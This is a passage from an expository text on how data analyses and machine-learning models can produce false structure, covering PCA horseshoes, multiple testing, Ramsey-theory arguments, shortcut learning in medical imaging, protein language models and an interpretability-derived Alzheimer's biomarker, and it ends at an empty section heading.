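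Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reply that Chari and Pachter used the wrong measures. They agree that the maps do not preserve distances, but show that these maps can preserve which cells are neighbours and which belong to the same class. Both sides can be right, because they judge different uses of a map. Two cells that lie side by side may well be similar, which is easy to check in the original data. The width of the gap between two islands, or the position of one island between two others, is much weaker evidence of how the groups are related. Mapping simulated data that has no clusters, with the same settings, shows how many islands the method produces by itself.

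### Waves from smoothed noise

PCA can produce waves from data in which nothing oscillates. In *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, Dyer and Kording (2023) discuss a paper by Shinn on such misleading patterns in neuroscience. They explain that the patterns PCA finds need not match the most intuitive explanation of the data.

A small example shows how this happens. Suppose a sensor takes four readings, and each is the sum of two neighbouring numbers in a row of five random ones. Neighbouring readings share one random number, so their correlation is 0.5, and all other pairs have a correlation of 0. With many such sensors, the table of correlations between the four moments is

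| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| **2** | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| **3** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **4** | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |

Random numbers smoothed by adding neighbours together can form a horseshoe when plotted using their two strongest eigenmodes. For four moments in time, the strongest eigenmode is (0.37, 0.60, 0.60, 0.37), with eigenvalue 1.81, which rises and falls like half a wave. The next is (0.60, 0.37, −0.37, −0.60), with eigenvalue 1.31, which is a full wave. With these two eigenmodes as coordinates, the four moments lie at (0.37, 0.60), (0.60, 0.37), (0.60, −0.37) and (0.37, −0.60), forming a horseshoe in order of time.

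Slow drift, a sluggish instrument or overlapping time windows would have a similar effect. A horseshoe therefore shows that nearby items resemble each other, but not why. Shuffling the order of the readings within each sensor would destroy the horseshoe, but would only confirm that the original data were smooth. A better null baseline is random data that is as smooth as the original.

Longer recordings also help distinguish a real oscillation from one created by the analysis. With eight readings instead of four, the strongest pattern in the example would still be half a wave, stretched over all eight, whereas a real oscillation would keep its period. The word counts provided another kind of evidence for the waves in the word vectors for months and years.

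### Testing groups on the data that defined them

The Cyprus preschool study tested its groups of children on the same answers that had defined them. Such a test can produce a large F statistic even when the data contain no separate groups. Suppose 200 people have scores that follow a single bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. K-means with two groups splits them near the middle, giving groups with average scores of about −0.8 and 0.8 and a standard deviation of about 0.6 within each. The F statistic is then about 350.

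The same thing can happen when biologists group cells by gene activity and then test which genes differ between the groups. Collecting new data does not solve the problem if the researcher sorts the new people by the same scores, because splitting another bell curve in the middle gives another F statistic of about 350.

One remedy is to compare the groups on a variable that was not used to form them and does not simply follow from the scores. Another is to run the whole procedure on simulated data with no groups and use the result as the baseline. In this example, a single bell curve produces an F of 350, while two real groups centred at −0.9 and 0.9, with the same overall spread, would produce about 900.

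## Patterns that hold in the data set but not in the world

Some misleading patterns are in the data set itself rather than coming from the tool used to look for them. Anyone who repeats the analysis will find them again, but they arose by chance or from the way people collected the data.

### Fifty million chances to be wrong

Ten thousand variables form about 50 million pairs. Researchers often judge a correlation by its p-value, the probability of getting one at least as strong if the two variables are unrelated. One unrelated pair in a thousand has a p-value below 0.001, so even if none of the variables are related, a search through all the pairs will find about 50,000 correlations below that threshold.

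The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false finding below 5%, each of the 50 million pairs would need a p-value below one in a billion. Many real but weak relations would not meet this threshold.

False-discovery control is more lenient than the Bonferroni correction, allowing some false findings but limiting their expected share of all findings. The usual method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with a limit of kq/m, where q is the acceptable share. It finds the largest k whose p-value is at or below its limit and reports the first k results. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.045 and 0.60, and q is 5%. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the procedure reports the first three results, while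 Bonferroni would report only the first.

The 5% is an average over all the data sets that researchers might have collected, and the share in any one data set can be far higher. In *Beware of counter-intuitive levels of false discoveries in datasets with strong intra-correlations*, Kanduri, Mamica and colleagues (2025) shuffled the group labels in real biological data, so any finding had to be false. In data on about 65 substances produced by metabolism, the procedure correctly reported no differences in about 96% of the shuffled data sets. In the rest, it sometimes reported a difference for as many as 85% of the substances.

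This happens because the substances rise and fall together. If 2,000 genes always do so, comparing them between two random groups of people amounts to a single test. Usually none of the genes differs between the groups, but occasionally they all do. So when variables are correlated, a biologist's hundreds of findings can all be false. Kanduri and colleagues found that two methods that were more cautious produced large batches of false findings less often, and fewer at a time, but also missed more real effects.

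False-discovery control can't correct for tests that a researcher ran and didn't count. It also doesn't help with patterns that come from biased data collection, because those patterns aren't due to chance. In a million records, even a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero and passes any of these corrections, whatever produced it.

### Must large data sets contain meaningless patterns?

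In *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, Calude and Longo (2016) argue that any sufficiently large data set must contain meaningless regularities. They were replying to Chris Anderson, a former editor of *Wired* magazine, who had claimed that large databases make scientific theories unnecessary.

The argument starts from Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies when order is unavoidable. At any party of six people, at least three all know one another or at least three are all strangers. Any one guest either knows at least three of the other five or is a stranger to at least three of them. Suppose the guest knows three. If two of those three know each other, they and the guest all know one another. If no two of them do, the three are all strangers. The same reasoning works with acquaintances and strangers swapped.

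Any long enough binary string must also contain a regular pattern. The string 01100110 doesn't have the same digit at any three evenly spaced positions. Adding a 0 puts zeros at positions 1, 5 and 9, and adding a 1 puts ones at positions 3, 6 and 9. All 512 binary strings of length nine contain such a pattern. General theorems extend both results to patterns of any chosen size, provided the data set is large enough. The theorems hold for every data set of that size, including one filled by tossing coins, so the pattern need not reflect anything about the world.

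Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. They argue that most correlations in large databases are spurious, because most long strings of digits are random, meaning that no program can compress them much.

The theorems are correct, but the patterns they guarantee are tiny compared with the data. A string of n random binary digits contains, on average, about n²/((k − 1)·2ᵏ) runs of k identical digits at evenly spaced positions. If this average is below one, some strings must contain no such run. For k = 100, the average stays below one up to about 10¹⁶ digits, so even a string of that length isn't guaranteed to contain a run of 100. *The Biological Consequences of the Computational World* (2017), which restates the argument informally, acknowledges that the required size is "huge".

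The step from "most strings" to "most correlations" is weaker still. It gives every possible database equal weight, as Ebtekar and colleagues' arithmetic did with every possible function, but real databases are not drawn at random. Calude and Longo themselves cite a benchmark in which good software shrank files by 13.6% on average. They calculate that a random string of just 2,048 digits has less than one chance in 10⁸² of shrinking that much. The files people keep are therefore very unlike typical strings, and we can infer little about them from a result about typical strings.

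*Using Ramsey Theory to Measure Unavoidable Spurious Correlations in Big Data* (Pawliuk and Waddell, 2019) treats the amount of pattern that any large data set must contain as a baseline. In a large group of people, at least about a quarter of all trios must be all acquaintances or all strangers, so only an excess over this share can be evidence of real structure. This minimum is often too low a baseline, though. If 80% of pairs, chosen at random, know each other, then about 0.8³ + 0.2³ = 52% of trios will be all acquaintances or all strangers by chance alone.

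A data set can grow by adding variables or by adding observations, and the two have opposite effects on chance correlations. Succi and Coveney (2018), in *Big Data*, therefore overstate the argument above when they say it proves that the ratio of true to false correlations falls steeply as data sets grow. Among 50 million unrelated pairs of variables, the strongest chance correlation is typically about 0.5 with 100 observations of each variable, but only about 0.06 with 10,000. Ten times as many variables would raise the first figure to about 0.6. These figures assume independent observations without extreme outliers. Succi and Coveney rightly point out that many complex systems, including financial markets and turbulent air, don't meet that condition. In such systems, chance correlations fade more slowly as observations accumulate.

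The argument refutes the idea that a regularity must be meaningful because the database is large. But it gives no reason to expect less from a larger database, and Calude and Longo say they are not criticising data mining itself.

### Shortcuts and confounders

More observations do not remove a pattern that comes from how people collected the data. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives the example of a model that must tell waterbirds from landbirds. A correlation between the answer and a feature irrelevant to the intended task, such as the background, is spurious, and a shortcut arises when the model relies on it. A confounder is a common cause that makes two things correlated although neither affects the other. Age, for example, makes grey hair and reading glasses go together.

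Some spurious correlations exist only in the data set. If one photographer took all the waterbird pictures and signed them, the signature would predict the answer only in that data set. Other spurious correlations also hold in the world, such as the one between waterbirds and water backgrounds, because waterbirds spend more time on water than other birds do. Whether this second kind is a problem depends on the task, since someone studying habitats would want the model to use the background.

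Models often rely on the shortcut even when the relevant feature is available. The shortcut may be easier to learn or less noisy. For example, a blue background is easier to detect than the shape of a foot. A large network can also memorise the few training examples where the shortcut fails, so those examples do little to make it learn anything about birds.

### Beer, beans and knees

In a 2024 paper in *Scientific Reports*, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient avoided beer or refried beans, which should be impossible. Dartmouth Health's *AI thought X-rays of your knees show if you drink beer* describes the study, which used images from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large research collection funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The networks did surprisingly well, though *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, a commentary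 on medical AI, describes their accuracy on refried beans as only moderate.

The networks were using traces of where and how staff had taken the X-rays, such as differences in equipment and clinic markers. Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) had already shown, in *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, that a network trained on the same collection could identify the clinical centre an X-ray came from with over 95% accuracy. The centres' patients also differed considerably in their demographics and outcomes.

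A network can predict a patient's habit just by recognising which centre the X-ray came from. Suppose two equally large centres contribute the X-rays, and 80% of patients drink beer at one and 40% at the other. Always guessing "drinks beer" is right 60% of the time. A network that recognises the centre can guess "drinks beer" for the first and "doesn't" for the second, and be right 70% of the time without any other information about the patient.

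Removing one such clue barely helped. Dartmouth Health reports that when researchers stopped a network from using one confounder, it learned another it had previously ignored. The networks could even learn to identify the year an X-ray was taken. Centre, machine and year are related and affect an image in many ways, so erasing a clinic's marker still leaves the contrast and sharpness typical of its equipment.

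Some of the accuracy may have come from patients' age, sex and body size, which models can estimate from medical images, according to *RoentMod*, a 2026 paper on chest X-rays. If knee images also reveal these traits, and beer drinkers differ from other people in them, part of the pattern would hold in other hospitals too, but it would not be evidence that drinking beer changes the knee.

### Shortcuts without labels

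The knee networks were trained on labels, so training rewarded the use of anything correlated with beer. A model trained without labels has no such target, but it can still rely on the wrong features. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues, 2024) shows this for several widely used models. The title refers to a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from the people watching it.

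BiLRP is a method for investigating why a model represents two images as similar. The similarity is an inner product, so each number in the representation contributes one term. BiLRP traces each term back through the network's layers to find which pairs of regions in the two images produced it.

The main medical test used PubMedCLIP, a model trained to match medical images with their captions. The team combined a large, older collection of chest X-rays that had no COVID-19 cases with a smaller GitHub collection that had both positive and negative cases. BiLRP showed that the model judged pairs of COVID-19 images similar because both had text printed on them. A classifier built on the model's representations scored well overall, but it wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of the GitHub images from patients without the disease. There were only 25 such images, so the exact rate is uncertain.

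The team also tested three general-purpose models. CLIP, which learns from images and captions, relied on a printed logo to match two pictures of garbage trucks. SimCLR and Barlow Twins, which learn from altered copies of images, used the trucks themselves. In pictures of fish, all three responded to the people and not to the fish. The table gives the accuracy of classifiers built on each model, before and after the test images were changed so that the misleading feature was useless.

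| Model | Task | Changed test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP | COVID-19 | GitHub X-rays only | 88.6% | 75.2% |
| CLIP | Types of truck | Logo added to every picture | 85.0% | 80.5% |
| SimCLR | Types of fish | Only pictures with people | 82.2% | 78.6% |
| Barlow Twins | Types of fish | Only pictures with people | 83.1% | 75.6% |
| Trained with labels | Types of fish | Only pictures with people | 86.2% | 84.2% |

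Kauffmann and colleagues trace these errors largely to the training objectives. Two crops of a fishing photograph often both include the person in the middle, so SimCLR can match them without learning about the fish. This is a case of the feature suppression described earlier. CLIP benefits from reading text because text in an image often helps identify its caption. However, CLIP also learned from different images, so comparing the models does not isolate the effect of the objective.

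Many developers build on the same pretrained model, so a flaw in it can affect tasks that its designers never considered. A classifier for fish diseases built on SimCLR would start from a representation that responds to anglers and contains little information about fish. Its developers could correct their own classifier, but every other team using SimCLR would have to do the same, and none of them could easily recover details that the representation has discarded.

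### When the model's structure is at fault

Factories use anomaly detection to find defective products without a list of possible defects. The model is trained only on pictures of good products and gives a high score to anything unlike them. Kauffmann and colleagues tested a simple version that adds up the squared pixel differences between a new picture and the most similar good ones. On five kinds of product, it had an F1 score of 0.92. F1 accounts for both missed defects and false alarms, and a perfect detector gets 1.

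They then resized the pictures with better software that smooths away jagged edges. The F1 score fell to 0.80, and the share of defects that the model missed rose from 4% to 26%. The sum of squared differences includes fine-grained noise from all over the picture as well as the defect. Smoothing removed much of that noise, which lowered every score and left many defective products below the threshold for an alarm. The F1 score of PatchCore, a more sophisticated detector, fell from 0.92 to 0.85.

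The model's formula lets noise affect every score, which explains this failure without any misleading correlation in the training pictures. Kauffmann, Ruff and colleagues (2020), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection*, had found similar faults in three other kinds of detector. One of them scored 94.7 at distinguishing good wood from damaged wood, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and perfection 100. But it responded mainly to the grain of the wood, and the regions behind its scores had a similarity of only about 32 out of 100 to the actual damage.

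The 2020 paper explains why. With thousands of pixels per picture, the distances between pictures become nearly equal, so comparing a picture with its nearest neighbours gives almost the same result as comparing it with the average of all the good pictures. Each plank's grain makes the whole picture differ from that average, while a small hole changes only a few pixels. More pictures of good wood would only make the average more precise, but combining several detectors with different weaknesses did improve the results.

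### Why an ordinary test misses shortcuts

A test set held back from the same collection contains the same shortcuts, as with the huskies in snow. If 95% of the birds in a collection appear against the expected background, a model that looks only at the background scores 95% on the held-out photographs but misclassifies every bird that appears against an unexpected one.

On a test set balanced to have equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds on each background, this model scores 50%, no better than guessing. Researchers also report worst-group accuracy, the score on whichever combination of bird and background the model handles worst, which here is zero. Both measures require someone to first suspect that the background matters and then record it for every photograph. Balancing several factors at once soon becomes impractical, because five clinics, four years, three machines and two sexes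 already make 120 groups of patients.

Testing a model on data from another site can reveal an unsuspected shortcut. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* cites work in which the accuracy of pneumonia detectors varied substantially between hospital systems. But a drop in accuracy doesn't prove that a model relied on a shortcut, since the new hospital may have sicker patients or older scanners. Steady accuracy doesn't rule out a shortcut either. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a 2026 paper on finding shortcuts in medical representations, mentions models that detect a collapsed lung by the drain doctors insert to treat it. Hospitals everywhere use such drains, so the shortcut could work at every new site and still fail for untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis.

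Researchers can test one suspected shortcut at a time by making counterexamples. For example, adding a logo to every truck lowered CLIP's accuracy but left SimCLR's and Barlow Twins' almost unchanged. *RoentMod* generates altered chest X-rays for the same purpose. Researchers can also cover part of the image. If a model still diagnoses a disease when the relevant organ is hidden, it must be using something else. *Mask of Truth* (2025) found strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays this way, but its accuracy tests showed no sign of them in eye photographs used to detect glaucoma. A shortcut could still exist inside the relevant region, because covering the region would hide the true sign and the false one together. Explanation methods have the same limitation, because a model can use the wrong feature within the right region.

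### How well repairs work

Once researchers know what a model is relying on, they can sometimes fix the model with a small change. Kauffmann and colleagues removed the parts of an early layer in CLIP that responded most to text, and accuracy on the trucks with added logos rose from 80.5% to 85.0%. After the software change, blurring the pictures before they reached the simple defect detector raised its F1 score from 0.80 to 0.93. In both cases the team tested the repair against the fault it had already diagnosed, so these results don't show whether the models had other faults.

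Published tests of repair methods tend to favour the methods. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses standard data sets such as Waterbirds, where researchers already know the shortcut. On a data set of coloured digits, it compares only methods with worst-group accuracy above 70%, which leaves out the clearest failures.

*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) sets harder conditions, with very little data and very strong shortcuts, as in many medical applications. It notes that independent researchers had not yet comprehensively tested several recent repair methods based on explanations. Such conditions make it hard to tell whether a repair has worked. If a test set has 250 waterbirds and 250 landbirds, and 5% of each appear against the wrong background, each of these two small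 groups has only 12 or 13 photographs. One more mistake lowers a group's accuracy by about eight percentage points.

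## Testing a discovered connection against outside evidence

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's syndrome, in which cold makes the blood vessels of the fingers close up. According to *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, the idea came from comparing the titles of papers on Raynaud's with those of papers on fish oil. The Raynaud's papers reported that patients tend to have thick blood and platelets that clump easily. The fish-oil papers reported that a fatty acid in the oil reduces both the thickness and the clumping. The two groups of papers did not cite each other, so a specialist in either subject could easily miss the link.

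Swanson called such links "undiscovered public knowledge", and *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* describes how to look for them. A researcher finds some papers that connect A with B and others that connect B with C, then asks whether A affects C. Swanson found other candidates this way, including a link between magnesium and migraine. The reasoning is similar to working out that Clara is Ann's grandmother but less reliable, because B may be only a sign of the disease. For example, lowering a fever does not cure the infection that causes it.

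*Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reports a test of the fish-oil idea on 32 patients. Researchers at Albany Medical College randomly assigned the patients to capsules of fish oil or olive oil, exposed them to cold and timed how long it took for blood to stop flowing in a finger. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from 31.3 minutes to 46.5 minutes after six weeks (p = 0.04). The benefit appeared only in patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without a known underlying disease.

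One of the trial's results is weaker than reported. Among the primary patients, cold no longer triggered an attack in 5 of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with 1 of the 9 who took olive oil. The paper gives a p-value of 0.05 for this difference, but Fisher's exact test, which suits small groups, gives about 0.16.

Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, presented an early report of the trial as support for the idea that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. A later review, *The efficacy of complementary and alternative medicine* (2009), covered 20 trials of alternative treatments for Raynaud's, three of them on essential fatty acids. It found no significant benefit from any nutritional supplement, though most of the trials were of poor quality. Swanson had found a new hypothesis that deserved a trial,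 but the usefulness of fish oil as a treatment remained unproved.

### Predicting future research from old abstracts

Swanson compared titles by hand. In *Unsupervised word embeddings capture latent knowledge from materials science literature*, Tshitoyan, Dagdelen and colleagues (2019) used word2vec to search for unnoticed links. They collected 3.3 million abstracts published between 1922 and 2018 and kept the 1.5 million about inorganic materials. Training gave every word and chemical formula a vector of 200 numbers.

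The team then ranked formulas by their similarity to "thermoelectric", the word for materials that turn heat into electricity. Some high-ranking materials had never shared an abstract with that word or its close relatives, and the team treated these as predictions. CsAgGa₂Se₄, for example, ranked high because the model associated it with terms such as "chalcogenide" and "band gap", also typical of known thermoelectrics. Similarly, the months can be put in order from how often each appears with words such as "ski" and "beach", even without counts of how often the months appear with one another.

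To test the predictions, the team trained separate models on only the abstracts available before each of 18 cut-off years, from 2001 to 2018, and took each model's 50 best predictions. Over the next five years, these materials were eight times as likely as a random unstudied material to appear in an abstract with a thermoelectric term. They were only three times as likely as a random material with a calculated band gap. Most thermoelectrics need a band gap, so this one piece of textbook knowledge accounts for much of the advantage.

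A model trained only on abstracts from before 2009 ranked CuGaTe₂ among its top five predicted thermoelectrics. Researchers reported it as a thermoelectric in 2012, and by 2019 it was among the best thermoelectrics known. Researchers suggested two of the others as good thermoelectrics eight or nine years after the model could have predicted them. By 2019 nobody had studied the remaining two, which contain expensive or toxic elements.

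A prediction counted as a success once somebody studied the material as a thermoelectric, even if it performed badly. The model may therefore have succeeded partly by predicting what researchers would study next, which is easier than predicting what works. Physics calculations did estimate performance, and they gave the model's top ten predictions an average power factor, one component of efficiency, 2.4 times that of known thermoelectrics. Among 83 materials with laboratory measurements, the model's ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the measured power factor, compared with 0.31 for the physics calculations. But researchers had already measured those 83 materials, so the abstracts may have contained hints about the results.

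The collection of abstracts also had gaps. The team searched by hand for the full model's top 150 predictions and found that other researchers had already studied 48 of them as thermoelectrics, in papers outside the collection. This supports the ranking, since the model had not seen those papers. It also means that some of the "future" discoveries in the historical test may have been published before the cut-off year. The team did not make and measure any of its new candidates.

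### Contacts in folded proteins

A protein is a chain of amino acids, mostly of 20 kinds, that folds into a compact shape, so amino acids far apart on the chain can end up touching. When a mutation changes one of a touching pair, the protein is more likely to keep working if the other changes to match. The two positions therefore tend to vary together across related proteins. Biologists call this coevolution, and like the association between months, it is a co-occurrence pattern.

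The protein language model ESM-2 is trained to fill in hidden amino acids, without any data on folded structures. Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested whether it had learned which positions touch in the folded protein. They tried all 20 amino acids at each position in a protein and recorded how the model's predictions changed at every other position. If a change at position 40 strongly affects the prediction for position 120, the model links the two positions.

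The team compared the strongest links in 1,431 proteins with structures that other researchers had determined by experiment. For a protein of 300 amino acids, for example, they checked the 150 strongest links between positions more than 24 places apart. On average, 80% of the links were real contacts, compared with 67% for a linear model fitted separately to each protein's relatives. The structures come from a different kind of measurement than the training sequences, so this agreement is strong evidence that the links reflect real contacts.

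The accuracy of ESM-2's predictions is not evidence that the model has learned the physics of folding. A protein folds without any information about its evolutionary relatives, yet the model is more accurate for proteins with more relatives in the training data. Zhang and colleagues examined 18 natural protein variants that lack part of a folded region. One variant of myoglobin, a protein that stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two of its helices. ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, predicted that the rest would keep almost the same shape as in the complete protein, which would expose water-repelling parts that the missing helices normally cover. A real chain would probably unfold or take another shape, although nobody had measured the shapes of these variants. AlphaFold2, which takes the sequences of a protein's relatives as input, made the same prediction.

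To find out what the model used instead, the team hid a whole protein except for two short segments that touch, then gradually revealed the neighbouring amino acids. For segments more than 100 positions apart, revealing 30 neighbours of each was enough to restore the predicted contacts in half the cases. This worked about two and a half times as well as revealing random positions. In one protein, the predicted contact was missing with 13 neighbours of each segment visible and fully present with 14.

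Zhang and colleagues conclude that ESM-2 stores statistics about pairs of short sequence patterns and looks them up. They calculate that a complete table of coevolution for 20,000 protein families would need about 261 billion numbers, or about 4 billion if each position had only four partners. ESM-2 models stop improving much at roughly 3 billion parameters, which is close to the size of the smaller table, though the comparison is rough. The experiments do not rule out that the model also recognises some whole folds.

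*Protein Language Models Fail To Capture Contact Predictions Under Invariant Relabeling* (Batra and Keluskar, November 2026) complicates this account. Batra and Keluskar consistently renamed the amino acids, so that one kind always became a particular other kind. Renaming doesn't affect which positions vary together, and a classical coevolution model fitted to the renamed sequences finds the same contacts. ESM-2 kept only 1.5% of its predicted contacts, averaged over nine proteins, about the level of chance. It kept 66% when the renaming exchanged only chemically similar amino acids.

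In the protein cytochrome c, exchanging similar amino acids at 76 of the 104 positions preserved 70% of the predicted contacts, while random substitutions at the same positions preserved about 1%. The number of changes therefore does not explain the difference. In another small protein, however, even exchanging similar amino acids destroyed most of the predictions.

Batra and Keluskar conclude that the models depend on the identity of the amino acids and do not work from coevolution alone. However, the test is harder for ESM-2 than for the classical model, because ESM-2 gets a single renamed sequence while the classical model gets a whole renamed family to learn from. Similarly, someone who knows which English words go together cannot use that knowledge on one sentence in an unknown cipher. MSA Transformer is a fairer comparison because it also reads a whole family when it makes a prediction,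 and it kept only 15% of its contacts. The results are therefore consistent with the models having stored statistics about real amino acids, but they are evidence against the idea that these models work out coevolution anew from each input.

The experiments show that a protein language model can get contacts right without relying on a representation of the forces that drive folding, and that it makes errors a physical model should avoid. *AI for Biologists* (2026) states that the model has no such representation, which is more than the experiments support.

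### A patient's sex in a photograph of the eye

Eye doctors did not know of any visible difference between the retinas of men and women. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues (2018) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients, using recorded facts such as age and sex as labels. On new patients, the area under the curve (AUROC) for sex was 0.97. This score is the chance that the network ranks a random man as more likely to be male than a random woman, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

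Korot and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, trained a similar model on 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large health study, and then tested it on 252 from a specialist eye hospital. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Among the hospital photographs, it was 85.4% for healthy eyes but 69.4% for eyes with disease at the fovea, the part of the retina that gives the sharpest vision. The features that indicate sex may therefore lie near the fovea, although disease could also have lowered accuracy in other ways.

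This connection was unusually easy to confirm, because a patient's sex is recorded independently of the photograph. The anatomical difference itself remained unexplained. The labels specified what the networks should predict, but neither the labels nor the networks' accuracy showed which part of the image made the prediction possible.

### DNA fragments and Alzheimer's disease

Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, from January 2026, describes how inspecting a model suggested a new medical marker. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, worked with Prima Mente, the company that built the model. The model, Pleiades, has 7 billion parameters and learned from human DNA and its methylation, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. It was trained first to predict the next token and then to reconstruct its input.

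Prima Mente trained a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on Pleiades's representations of DNA fragments from the blood of 81 people, about half of whom had the disease. Probes could accurately predict each fragment's methylation and length from the last layer of Pleiades. Goodfire then trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and found nine features that accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter most, based on earlier literature.

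Goodfire also plotted the representations and found that they followed a U-shaped curve as fragment length increased. PCA produces such a curve from almost any quantity that varies smoothly, so the shape adds little evidence. The report singles out the curvature at 167 base pairs, the length of DNA wound around one protein spool plus a short linker, but describes it as a minimum in one passage and a peak in another.

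The test on new people was more informative because it measured fragment length directly instead of relying on representations from Pleiades, though the team still used Pleiades's curve to choose some of the length ranges. Goodfire calculated seven measures of fragment length in each of 354 regions of the genome, giving 2,478 candidate features. It kept the 11 that were selected most consistently in the original 81 people, trained a simple classifier on them, and tested it on 25 people from a separate study. It did the same with methylation and with estimates of which cells the DNA came from.

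| Information used | AUROC in the 25 new people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cells of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The signal carried over to new samples, but 25 people are too few to show how strong it is. The intervals for length and methylation overlap widely, so the claim that length generalises better is still uncertain. If the true score is 0.78, narrowing the interval to roughly 0.73–0.83 would take about 330 people, half of them with the disease.

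Fragment length could also reflect how a clinic stores blood and extracts DNA rather than the disease, and Goodfire acknowledges that the measure may follow a confounder. To reduce differences between batches, the team used each region's rank within a person instead of its absolute value. The combined classifier scored 0.51 on a Parkinson's data set. This suggests that it does not detect brain disease in general, but it could also have failed because laboratories prepared the samples differently.

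An earlier paper, *Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease*, found no significant difference in DNA fragment length between 35 patients and 35 healthy people (medians of 167 and 165 base pairs, p = 0.451). It measured overall length, so it could have missed changes confined to particular regions. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond*, a review from September 2025, had already discussed fragment patterns in neurodegenerative disease. Goodfire's narrower claim to novelty is that nobody had systematically applied these patterns to Alzheimer's.

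Goodfire's research report describes the work as an early proof of concept, while the company's *Life Sciences* page calls it the "first major finding in the natural sciences" from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The evidence fits the more cautious description, because the marker has so far passed one small test in new people and still needs a large one. Prima Mente is using Pleiades in a clinical study at 15 UK sites, according to the trade publication GEN, but the article gives no results.

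### An order for the tests

The kind of evidence differed between these cases, and no single test deals with all four sources of false structure. The table lists six tests, roughly from the fewest resources needed to the most.

| Test | What it can exclude | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the analysis on shuffled data | Chance, and patterns that the analysis produces even without the connection | Biased data collection and some effects of training |
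| Train again from new random starting points | Accidents of a single training run | Chance patterns in the data, biased collection, and effects common to every run |
| Train with a different objective | Patterns that the first objective imposed | Chance patterns and biased collection, if the data are the same |
| Test on a later period or another site | Chance, and biases peculiar to one time or place | Biases common to all sites, and effects of training or analysis that recur |
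| Change the model's input or internal activity | Features that the analysis found but the model does not use | Chance patterns and biased collection |
| Do a fresh experiment on the thing itself | Biased collection in the original data, and effects of training and analysis | Chance, if the experiment is small, and flaws in the experiment |

Even a well-designed shuffled baseline cannot detect a shortcut. The networks that predicted beer drinking from knee X-rays would easily beat one, because shuffling the answers also breaks the link between the answers and the clinics.

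Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidate connections, of which 20 are real, 80 come from biased collection and 900 are due to chance. A shuffling test that passes 90% of the real and biased connections but only 1% of the chance ones leaves 18 real, 72 biased and 9 chance connections, so fewer than one in five of the survivors is real. If the survivors are then tested at a new site, where 90% of the real ones pass but only 10% of the biased ones and 1% of the chance ones, about 16 of the remaining 23 are real.

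A connection can fail one of the middle tests and still be real. Two training runs may differ only in harmless ways, such as rotated axes, and a different objective may not reward keeping the relation. Agreement between objectives therefore raises confidence in the connection, while disagreement mainly shows that the finding depends on the objective.

A split by time is most convincing when researchers fix their predictions before they see the outcomes. Tshitoyan and colleagues kept later abstracts out of each historical model, but they designed the method in 2019, when they already knew which materials had succeeded. They tuned its settings on word analogies rather than on the thermoelectric predictions, which limits the problem. Goodfire split its data by site, using a separate cohort, but it tried at least six combinations of features on the same 25 people, so the best score is probably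 a little too high.

Intervening on a model can show how it makes predictions, but confirming a connection it has found requires outside evidence. Hiding and renaming amino acids revealed how protein models reach their predictions, but only experimental structures could show that the predicted contacts exist. Goodfire estimated the influence of its nine features from gradients, which measure how the output would respond to a small change in each feature. Altering those features and checking whether the diagnosis changes would be a stronger test of whether the classifier depends on them. Even a clear result would not establish whether fragment length is related to Alzheimer's or to how the blood was handled.

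The last test is an experiment. The Albany researchers assigned fish oil at random, so the groups could differ in diet or age only by chance. In 32 patients, chance can still produce a sizeable difference, so a first success needs repeating. Experiments can also test connections found by searching inside a model. *AI for Biologists* describes how researchers simulated gene deletions in Geneformer, a model trained on biological data, to identify possible treatment targets for a heart-muscle disease, which later experiments supported.

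### When nobody can interpret or test the connection

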